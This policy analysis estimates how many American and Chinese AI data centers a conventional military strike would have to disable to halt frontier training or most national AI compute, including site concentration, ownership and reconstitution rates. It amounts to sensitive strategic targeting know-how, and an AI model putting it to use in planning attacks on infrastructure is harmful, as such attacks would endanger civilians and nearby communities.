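# Dispersed and Hardened AI Compute in the United States and China, and the Size of Strike Needed to Disable It

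## What would have to be disabled, and why the size of the strike matters

Companies train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at a time, in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Frontier compute means these chips and the power and networking they need to train or run the leading models at scale. Most of the companies at the frontier are American or Chinese. Since 2025 several writers on AI policy have argued that a government might one day attack a rival's data centers, or threaten to, to stop a model it considers too dangerous. Whether such a threat is believable depends a good deal on how large an attack with conventional weapons would have to be. An attack on fifty complexes of buildings would have a different chance of success, and carry a different risk of war, than an attack on one.

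### Inside an AI data center

An AI data center consists of halls of racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the chips. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, a standard NVIDIA rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation). It draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Cables and switches join the racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job.

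An AI data center gets its power from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and diesel generators cover short interruptions. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat. A liquid coolant carries the heat from the chips to water, and large chillers outside the buildings release it into the air. Satellite images show the chillers clearly, which makes a big AI data center hard to hide.

The supporting equipment uses more power than the GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that for each watt a GPU uses, the rest of the server uses another 0.53 watts. Switches and management computers add 14 percent to that total, and cooling, lighting and losses add 40 percent on top. The site therefore needs 2.44 watts for each GPU watt (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), so the GPUs take about 41 percent of its power at peak. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus (one fenced location with one or more data center buildings) can power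 somewhat fewer than 6,300 standard racks, or 450,000 GPUs.

Such numbers go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system of March 2025 had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, and drew 300 megawatts of power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

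Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator. A single site in its database may therefore be several campuses, and an attacker would have to disable each of them.

### Training, inference and the scarcity of chips

Training is how a model learns patterns from data. Inference is running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10^26 calculations and a chatbot's answer at around 10^14, so one such run takes about as much calculation as a trillion answers.

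With the algorithms of 2025, training also needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Inference can run almost anywhere, because distance from the user adds little to the response time. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, by Epoch AI's calculation, while a model needs something like ten seconds to write a thousand words. A company that loses one campus can therefore serve its customers from another, up to the capacity it has left.

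From the outside, a training site and an inference site can look the same, because both use the same chips. The chips also do a lot of work that is neither final training runs nor serving customers. Ostrovsky shows that final runs take less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the rest going to experiments and abandoned models.

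The chips are the hardest part of a campus to replace. They are also the largest expense. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI models the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data center at $8.5 million per megawatt per year, with servers accounting for 60 percent, or about $5 billion a year. That share partly reflects accounting, since Epoch AI writes servers off much faster than buildings. Buildings would be a larger share of upfront spending.

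But supply is a bigger obstacle than money to replacing the chips. In 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that cloud companies were willing to spend even more but couldn't, because factories could not make enough advanced chips and memory. All three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. According to Epoch AI, four American chip designers took more than 90 percent of this memory in 2025 and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. A country that lost its chips would be trying to buy output that other customers had already claimed.

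A determined owner can build a data center quickly. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center into service in 122 days, though OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, was expected to take around two years. As of 2026, racks take longer to replace than a grid connection, but that may change. SemiAnalysis describes earlier phases in which chip packaging or electricity limited the buildout, and if electricity became the limit again, the grid connection might take longer.

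Because chips are scarce, it matters to an attacker whether a strike destroys a site's chips or only stops the site from working, though the two results look the same at first. If the site stops working but its chips survive, which analysts call functional defeat, the owner can repair the site or move the chips. If the strike destroys the chips, the owner has to wait for new ones. Reconstitution means regaining lost computing, whether by repairing the site, getting new chips or reassigning surviving ones.

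### Where the idea of a strike comes from

Some of the interest comes from people who design treaties. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and puts large groups of AI chips under inspection. Article XII would let a party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules take "Protective Actions", up to military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must minimize harm to civilians where practical. The commentary refers to "narrowly targeted airstrikes".

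Narrow airstrikes are much better suited to a violator with one secret cluster than to a great power that leaves the agreement. The ceiling of 10^24 calculations is about a hundredth of what a recent frontier training run used. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's planned capacity at 2 × 10^21 calculations per second, so in principle that one campus could reach the ceiling in 500 seconds, and one percent of its chips could do it in about 14 hours. Real runs achieve only part of peak speed, and passing the ceiling falls far short of building superintelligence. Still, a strike meant to hold a large country to that limit could leave very little of its computing capacity intact.

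The other motive comes from deterrence theory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI, or close to losing control of it, will sabotage the rival's project before either happens. The paper argues that sabotage, which can escalate from spying and cyberattacks to missiles on data centers, is much easier than protection, and that no power dares to bid openly for dominance because every power knows this.

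Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary, since cyberattacks could disable a rival's project. Their escalation ladder still includes strikes, and ranks them by size. Attacks on data centers or their power plants occupy one rung. A "large scale attack on many datacenters" belongs to the rung above, which they label broader hostilities and which also includes threats to assets unrelated to AI. If disabling a rival's project meant striking three sites, the threat would fall on the lower rung. If it meant striking sixty, a leader would be threatening something close to general war, and the rival would have more reason to doubt the threat. Critics contest MAIM on several other grounds, but this objection can be tested by estimating how many sites a strike would have to hit.

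In 2026 Iran struck commercial data centers in the Gulf. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, explain that data centers are attractive targets because they are large, fixed and costly.

### Four aims that need different strikes

"Disabling a country's AI" can mean at least four things. They are easier to tell apart using a hypothetical country that has a million AI chips, half on five campuses of 100,000 chips each and half at fifty sites of 10,000 each.

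An attacker's smallest goal would be to stop one training run. If the run uses a single cluster, disabling that site is enough. But the interruption may be short. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, and final training runs use a small part of their research computing, so a company with a second large cluster can pause its experiments there and resume the run.

Disabling one company's leading project takes more. Suppose the company trains and experiments on two of the large campuses and three of the small sites. The attacker would have to identify and disable all five, but Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often cannot be sure who is using the computing inside a finished data center. The country would also still have 770,000 chips, which the company could rent or the government could requisition on its behalf. This is a realistic possibility, since Epoch AI finds that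 the companies building the leading models do not use most of the world's AI compute.

Removing 90 percent of the nation's AI compute takes a much larger attack, on forty-five sites. The attacker has to hit all five campuses, which hold half the chips, and forty of the fifty small sites, which hold another 40 percent. Dispersal, the spreading of the same computing over more sites, works by increasing the number of small sites an attacker must hit. Real AI compute is also spread well beyond the largest sites. The 13 large American data centers in Epoch AI's database in late 2025 held about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, though their share of American computing would be higher. Only an attack that removes most of a country's AI compute would do much to stop it from using the models it already has, because a finished model can run wherever a copy of it and enough chips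 remain.

Destroying a fixed number of sites would not keep the compute disabled, because new chips could replace what was lost. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. At that rate, the invented country would go from one million chips to three million in a year. If a strike on New Year's Day left it with 100,000 chips and the two million new ones still arrived, it would end the year with 2.1 million, or 70 percent of what it would have had. War might interrupt the deliveries or deter investors, but an attacker who wants the loss to last cannot count on that. The attacker would have to strike again as new sites open, attack the fabs (the factories that make the chips), or use the pause to reach an agreement.

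So, depending on the aim, an attacker would have to strike one site, five, or forty-five in the same country, or wage a campaign with no end date. Much confusion about the vulnerability of AI comes from applying the number for one of these aims to another.

### The required strike

The required strike is the smallest attack that has at least a probability *p* of causing a delay of at least *D*. Without values for both *p* and *D*, a claim that "a few missiles would do it" has no definite meaning.

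The delay has to be measured against something, such as the date at which a country reaches a given level of AI capability. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counts Chinese sabotage as successful if it sets American AI development back by at least six months. That might be enough for a government that wanted time to negotiate a treaty, but one that wanted time to solve the safety problems of superintelligence might need years, and a much larger attack.

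The more sites an attacker has to disable, the less likely it is to disable them all. If it has a 90 percent chance of disabling each site it hits, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of disabling all five of the company's sites is 59 percent (0.9^5). Its chance of disabling all forty-five sites is under 1 percent (0.9^45). To be 90 percent sure of disabling all forty-five, the attacker would need a 99.8 percent chance at each one, or would have to hit more sites than its aim requires so that it could still succeed if some strikes failed.

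To estimate the size of strike needed, a planner first counts the sites that hold the share of computing the strike is meant to disable. The planner then estimates how many weapons each site would take, which depends on its size and on any hardening, meaning protective structures, burial, spare equipment or air defense. Adding up the weapons over all the sites gives the size of the attack. The next step is to estimate how much computing would survive, in places the attacker missed or in machines that still work after a repair, and how fast the rest would return. Those two estimates determine the delay. If it is shorter than the stated goal, the planner has to add sites and repeat the calculation.

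A strike could also harm people who have nothing to do with frontier training. Chatbots, business software and research projects run on the same kinds of chips, often on the same campus, and nearby towns may share the power supply. This harm tends to grow with the number of sites hit. An attack large enough to produce the delay can therefore be too large to pass the proportionality test in Scher and colleagues' Article XII.

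## How many sites hold American frontier compute

Epoch AI, which has the best public count of AI sites, tracked 99 AI data centers worldwide in late 2026, most of them American. Their computing equipment could draw 15.7 gigawatts (IT power, which excludes cooling). The Energy Mag, in *Mapping Out America's AI Data Center Boom* (2026), counts 3,995 American data centers of all kinds, with roughly 2,900 in operation, but most of those do ordinary computing such as storage and web hosting.

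### How outsiders count the sites

Early counts relied on what companies and journalists had published. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* catalogued more than 500 systems that way, but captured only 10 to 20 percent of the computing that existed. In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a second database, which uses satellite images and permits to check the companies' claims.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, an analyst usually starts with an announcement or news report and then looks for the site on satellite images. Large cooling units and rows of backup generators distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The analyst uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and uses that to estimate its IT power. Air-quality permits, which list the generators' capacity, and grid operators' notices of large new customers provide further evidence. Some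 companies disclose which chips they use. For the others, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It then expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same total peak speed.

For OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Epoch AI found six estimates of the power each building needs, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size could change the ranking of similarly sized sites, but would rarely make a small site look like a large one. Some errors are larger. A first estimate for a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

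The count also depends on where one site ends and the next begins. SemiAnalysis groups neighboring campuses that Epoch AI ranks separately, according to *Data Centers 2026*, a newsletter article on the largest campuses. Outsiders can't easily compare the two lists site by site, because SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies rather than publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. While studying a Meta site in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites there too, which would count as three sites by owner but might count as one by location.

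### How concentrated the known sites are

The share of American compute at the largest sites can be calculated from site-by-site estimates that Epoch AI published in June 2026, though no source gives the share itself. At that time, 35 of the listed American sites were running AI chips, with a combined capacity of about 7.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Largest American sites, June 2026 | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of the listed total |
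|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 million | 41% |
| 10 | 4.4 million | 61% |
| 30 | 6.9 million | 97% |
| 35 | 7.2 million | 100% |

Seven sites held half of the listed capacity, and 24 held 90 percent.

The companies differ greatly in how widely they have spread their chips. Google owned 24 percent of the listed capacity, at 13 sites, none of them among the five largest. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owned 12 percent at just two sites. An attacker would therefore need 13 successful strikes to remove Google's share, but only two to remove SpaceXAI's. Meta and Microsoft each owned 18 percent, Amazon 15 percent and Oracle 7 percent. Worldwide, ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This does not necessarily mean that compute is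 at fewer sites, since a large owner can have many, as Google does.

Four states held 57 percent of the listed American capacity in June: Ohio (18 percent), Texas (15), Indiana (12) and Tennessee (12). Texas has the most sites on the late-2026 list, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each.

The ranking of the largest sites changes within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in early November, put a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and Abilene at 824. A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, which makes it the largest again. The five largest sites now have 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the total for all 99 sites. The share in June was 41 percent, but the two figures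 are hard to compare because the June share covers only American sites and measures computing instead of power. Epoch AI has also kept adding smaller and foreign sites, which lowers the share of the largest ones even if no chips have moved.

The five largest campuses on Epoch AI's list of planned sites would have about 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, twice as much as today's five largest. Their share of the total may not rise, however, because capacity elsewhere is growing too. At its 2025 rate, the world's stock of AI compute doubles every seven and a half months, nearly as fast as capacity at the largest single site, so that site roughly keeps its share. The planned share of the top 10 or 30 isn't available because the June table lacks capacity figures for several OpenAI campuses under construction. Construction plans also slip. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin campus to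 be complete by September 2027, but a year later it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028.

### The compute that is not on the list

These shares cover only known compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch has more trouble spotting sites under 100 megawatts. One of Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

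These gaps matter little to an attacker who wants to disable a few of the largest campuses, but a great deal to one who wants to remove 90 percent of American compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on American soil as of May 2025. If that share still holds, and unlisted chips need about as much power as listed ones for the same computing, then the listed sites' 15.7 gigawatts is 46 percent of a world total of about 34 gigawatts, of which about 26 are American. The attacker would have to disable 23 of those 26. Even if all 99 listed sites were American and the attacker disabled every one, it would need another 7.3 gigawatts from unlisted sites. At an assumed 50 megawatts each, that means almost 150 more sites, for a total of about 250.

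This number is very uncertain. If the unlisted sites average 100 megawatts, the total falls to about 170. If Epoch AI's coverage is 30 percent, it rises to about 490, and if coverage is 79 percent, the listed sites alone would be enough. Public data therefore support a confident statement that seven sites held half of known American compute in June, but only a guess at how many sites hold the last tenth that an attacker would need.

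### Training campuses and the rest of the fleet

Frontier developers use only part of this compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta used about half of its machine-learning compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

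Training and inference may also share a site. Epoch AI cautions that the operator of a large data center can divide it among several users and run many jobs at once. Still, a site's size indicates whether it could host a large training run. By June 2026, thirteen American sites had at least 200,000 H100-equivalents each, as much as the world's largest site had in early 2025. A developer who lost one of them could in principle have repeated an early-2025 run at any of the other twelve, if the owners made enough capacity available.

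Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site had in late 2026. Among the American campuses with capacity estimates in the June table, only two were due to pass that size by January 2028. A run on that scale would have to use either one of very few sites or several campuses together.

For an attack on one company's project, who uses a site matters more than who owns it. Epoch AI names OpenAI as a user of five of the 35 American sites and Anthropic as a user of six, including both SpaceXAI sites in Memphis. These are minimums, because many rental deals are secret and both companies also rent capacity elsewhere. The numbers are likely to rise. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI forecasts its data center capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The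 largest campus on the planned list would have less than 2.3 gigawatts, so even 10 gigawatts would take at least five campuses.

Inference can also run in the wider fleet of cloud data centers, which is distributed differently. Northern Virginia has none of the five largest AI campuses, but it holds nearly 12 percent of the world's capacity in very large cloud data centers, with about 250 data centers in Loudoun County alone, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*.

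### What pulls compute together and what pushes it apart

Power and permitting requirements favor large campuses, as does the data traffic of training. A developer must secure a grid connection or build its own generation, obtain air-quality permits for its generators, and often negotiate a tax agreement with the local government. Once these are in place, adding a building at the same location is usually easier than starting again elsewhere. New sites therefore tend to cluster near major power lines and fiber networks in the Midwest and South.

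The same need for power eventually forces companies to spread out. A one-gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, and few places can supply that at short notice. Local opposition also pushes companies to disperse. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes public resentment of the electrical and water projects that supply the sites, and adds that a foreign adversary could amplify it. The wish to be near users adds little to this pressure. The cloud market already shows signs of a shift. TechRadar reports that capacity in Texas grew by 71 percent, against 36 percent worldwide, while future development appears to be moving away from Northern Virginia.

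These pressures are commercial, and they disperse compute only by accident. A company that cannot get two gigawatts in one place may build two campuses of one gigawatt each. An attacker would then have to hit two sites instead of one, but still far fewer than if the company had spread the same capacity across fifty small sites.

### American compute abroad

Some of the overflow goes to other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute this to American grid limits, slow permitting and domestic politics, and to Gulf states' offers of energy and capital. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also starts from the constraints on domestic capacity.

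American companies still had little known compute abroad in June 2026. Epoch AI listed an Oracle site in Indonesia and a site in Portugal that Microsoft uses, which together had about 116,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 2 percent of the total at the 35 American sites, though Epoch AI's coverage outside the United States is thinner. Epoch AI also listed a larger site in Malaysia without naming an owner or user.

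G42, an Emirati AI company, is building a campus for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates as part of the Stargate data center program. Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. OpenAI had about 1.7 million in total at the end of 2025. If the campus opens on schedule, an attack in early 2028 that destroyed every OpenAI site in the United States but spared the Emirati campus would leave the company with more compute than it had at the end of 2025, provided the Emirati government let it keep using the chips.

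A state at war with the United States would also have to bomb the Emirates to remove that capacity, and attack a second NATO member to reach the site in Portugal. At least one site in the United States has a foreign user too. Epoch AI names the Emirati company G42, along with Anthropic, as a user of a site in New York State.

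## Where China's AI compute is and what its distribution program does

China's central government has had a plan since 2021 for where data centers should go, whereas American companies chose their own sites and spread them out because of power shortages. The Chinese program, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, moves computing from the crowded coast to provinces far inland. The government's documents give economic reasons for the move, though on a map it looks like a defense against attack.

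### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Four central agencies, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planner), outlined the program in May 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Latest National Infrastructure Project Spotlights Computing Capabilities*. Their implementation plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, groups regions by demand and resources. The regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu-Chongqing have the users, but new data centers there must fit the local supply of land, water and electricity. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have renewable energy and a climate suited to data centers.

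The plan also divides computing by how long a user can wait. Data centers inside cities handle jobs such as high-frequency trading and connected cars, with a one-way network delay of at most 10 milliseconds. Larger data centers outside the cities are allowed up to 20 milliseconds, for work such as video calls and AI inference. The four western regions take mostly work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis. *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (张, 2026), a state television report, summarizes this in a slogan that assigns urgent jobs to the east and slow jobs to the west.

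In February 2022 the agencies approved eight hubs containing ten "data center clusters", according to China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022). Each cluster is a development zone where many companies build, not a set of chips networked for one job, so "zone" is a clearer word. *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West* (Jin, 2022) counts five hubs in the west and three in the east. Another motive was to reduce vacancy in central and western data centers, which Wang Jiandong, a planning official at the State Information Center, called one of the program's starting points in *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进* (杨 and 何, 2022).

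Later plans steered more new computing to the hubs and tried to connect them. A December 2023 plan for a national computing network set a target for the hubs to take more than 60 percent of new computing by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). Under an action plan on green data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, new large data centers should go first to the zones, and cities using less than half of their existing data center racks should generally not plan new large ones. Another plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link most of the country's public computing through common standards by 2028.

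By 2026 the "8+10+3" layout had eight hubs, ten zones and three areas that develop computing and electricity together. The NDRC told reporters in June that 145 trunk cables served the hubs and that delays between hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds (黃 2026, *《駐京專電》發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*). An NDRC official expects the network to attract another 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of direct investment by 2030, mostly from outside the government (HK01, *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*).

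### Scattered across provinces, gathered on the ground

Eastern Data, Western Computing spreads computing across more provinces. Within each province, though, it concentrates computing at fewer sites, which is the opposite of military dispersal. The 2021 plan steers large data centers into zones, and initially allowed one zone in each of the four western hubs and at most two in each of the others. The green data center plan encourages local governments to merge small, scattered data centers into larger ones.

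The zones can be compact. 杨 and 何 describe an industrial park in the Qingyang zone, in Gansu, that covers 17,000 mu, or about 11 square kilometers. Epoch AI would count a park that small as one data center if its buildings shared an owner. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has over 125 EFLOPS of computing, according to 廉 (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second, roughly what 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips can do at the 16-bit precision that Chinese statistics use. So the whole city has less compute than any of the thirteen largest American sites had in June 2026.

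The security provisions in the 2021 plan deal with data leaks, personal information and network monitoring. None requires distance between buildings or spare sites, and nothing in the plan suggests concern about bombing.

The program may still make an attack harder, because an attacker coming from the Pacific would have to reach much farther into Chinese airspace to hit Gansu than Shanghai. Cheap power also draws compute beyond the eight hubs. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) provides for clusters of over 10,000 chips in Xinjiang to serve customers in Chongqing, about 2,000 kilometers away.

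How China's data centers are connected could matter more than where they are. If they all followed common standards, the government could more easily move a project from a bombed site to surviving ones. In 2026 China was far from having such a network. A national platform had pooled 362 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to udn's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026), or about 14 percent of the country's AI compute. The government can monitor far more compute than it can schedule. At the end of July its monitoring platform covered 1,450 of China's 2,450 EFLOPS of AI compute, as 高 and 向 (2026) reported for the state news agency in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS*. In an emergency, officials would at least know where to find many of the chips they might want to requisition.

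### The Third Front

China has dispersed its industry against attack before. In 1964, with the Soviet alliance broken and the United States escalating its war in Vietnam, Mao Zedong pressed for a second industrial base deep in the interior, out of reach of an enemy that took or bombed the coast. Planners called this region the Third Front, and their rule for siting factories was "near mountains, dispersed, hidden" (靠山、分散、隐蔽).

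By the usual estimate, the Third Front took about two-fifths of the state's capital construction spending between 1964 and 1980. Its projects in the interior included a steelworks at Panzhihua, a truck industry at Shiyan, the Chengdu-Kunming railway and many arms factories. Nobody ever bombed them, so it is impossible to say how well they would have survived a war.

The program's drawbacks are clearer. Workers had to haul parts between workshops in separate valleys, and the factories were far from their suppliers and customers. When the danger of war receded, the government closed or merged many plants and moved others to cities. The economist Barry Naughton argued in *The Third Front* (1988) that the program did more lasting damage to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

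Several of today's hubs are in the same provinces, and one in Guizhou has servers in mountain caves, though state television praises the caves for their cool air. But companies now go west to save money, while the Third Front's planners accepted high costs for survival. The NDRC's spokeswoman said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. Local governments also advertise their computing capacity to attract investors, whereas Mao's planners kept their factories secret.

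A company that moves west for cheap electricity has no reason to split one campus into ten. Government payments to companies for building small, separate sites that made no commercial sense would be much better evidence of military dispersal than the hubs' locations.

### AI chips, empty racks and the eastern cities

China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to official figures reported by udn. In the western hubs, AI chips provide nearly all of the computing. Their share is 96 percent in Hohhot and over 90 percent in Guizhou, where total capacity passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). In Jiangsu, on the coast, the share is 74 percent (65.5 of 88.3 EFLOPS), based on figures in the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). These shares are a poor guide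 to how many data centers are used for AI. An AI chip does so many more calculations than an ordinary processor that a province could have mostly ordinary data centers and still get most of its computing from AI chips.

It is harder to establish how much of this capacity is idle, partly because people confuse empty racks with chips that have no work to do. The government's target for the end of 2025 was to have at least 60 percent of racks in use, so officials were prepared to accept up to 40 percent empty. As for chips, an executive at the national supercomputing network's main site in Zhengzhou told Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) that use across the network had risen from under 50 percent to full load, but he works for the company that provides the service. Nobody seems to publish a national figure for idle AI chips.

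Large companies report a shortage of computing power. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told 杨 (2026) in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* that the company had never had quite enough. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3 percent in 2025, below its target, mainly because it couldn't buy enough GPUs. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026) reports a July 2026 Goldman Sachs finding that Chinese customers were moving into new data centers more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce. So some halls are probably empty because their chips have not arrived. An attacker could waste weapons on these halls, and after an attack the owners of surviving chips could move them into any empty halls still standing.

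It is also unclear how much compute is still near the eastern cities. According to 高 and 向, over 85 percent of AI compute is in the eight hubs and the three power-linked areas. But the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this figure doesn't show how much compute has moved west. A new data center an hour from Beijing can count toward the 85 percent. Guizhou and Hohhot together had roughly 255 EFLOPS of AI compute around the end of 2025, about 16 percent of the national total.

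Electricity use gives a better idea of where computing is growing. Over the past three years, computing in the Inner Mongolia hub used an average of 66.5 percent more power each year, compared with 33.3 percent in the hub around Beijing, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026). At those rates, use more than quadrupled in Inner Mongolia and more than doubled around Beijing, so computing is growing faster in the west but is still growing in the east.

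### China's share of the world's AI compute

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, according to estimates made by two quite different methods. Epoch AI used customs records and chip production data to trace where AI hardware went between 2022 and June 2026. It estimates that China received less than 10 percent of the new computing power and the United States about 72 percent, as reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

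China's share can also be estimated from Chinese statistics. China reported 1,590 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025 (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Epoch AI's January 2026 world total of just over 15 million (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). The share would be closer to 5 percent if Chinese data centers report the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for certain calculations.

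An older official claim is three times as high. *中国算力发展指数白皮书 (2023 年)* (2023), from the state research institute CAICT, put China's share of the world's computing power at 33 percent in 2022. But that count includes more than 20 million ordinary servers, so it has little bearing on frontier AI.

China's share of the world's AI compute has probably fallen during 2026. China's official total grew by 63 percent in the first nine months, while the world's stock would have grown by about 130 percent if it kept doubling every seven and a half months. Epoch AI also estimates that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of the year.

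Domestic chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad all make the estimate less certain. Chinese companies' chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026). The sales data behind Epoch AI's January total covered Huawei but no other Chinese chip designer. Including the others could raise its total for China by up to a quarter, or by less if their chips are slower than the ones already counted. Even with the full quarter added, China's share would be about 12 percent.

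Customs data would also miss a smuggled chip, or count it toward the country it passed through. Chan lists smuggling and access to overseas computing among the likely reasons that Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones, but gives no amounts. Raising China's share by one percentage point in January 2026 would have taken about 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. That many chips would matter a great deal to one developer but would hardly change the national total.

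The same is true of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. American critics have accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Outsiders also can't tell whether to count the unattributed Malaysian site on Epoch AI's list as Chinese compute. If a Chinese company were training its best model there, an attack on every data center in China would not stop the training run. The United States would have easier ways to stop it, though, such as pressing the host government or the company that rents out the chips.

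### What a list of Chinese sites would look like

Outsiders have counted many Chinese data centers but know little about what is in them. According to World Journal, SemiAnalysis tracks over 1,000 Chinese facilities with more than 24 gigawatts of combined capacity, compared with an expected 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. The Chinese total is over 40 percent of the US total, but China has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Many of the Chinese facilities do ordinary computing, and some are waiting for chips.

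Narrower counts are more useful. Antonio-Vila's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) reports that Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project found more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024, but some of the announced centers may never open. The count most useful to an attacker is the official number of centers with over 10,000 AI chips each, which rose from 42 at the end of 2025 to 52 at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026).

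These centers are small by American standards. Even if all 2,592 EFLOPS were at the 52 centers, they would average 50,000 H100-equivalents each. The 35 American sites on Epoch AI's June list averaged about 206,000.

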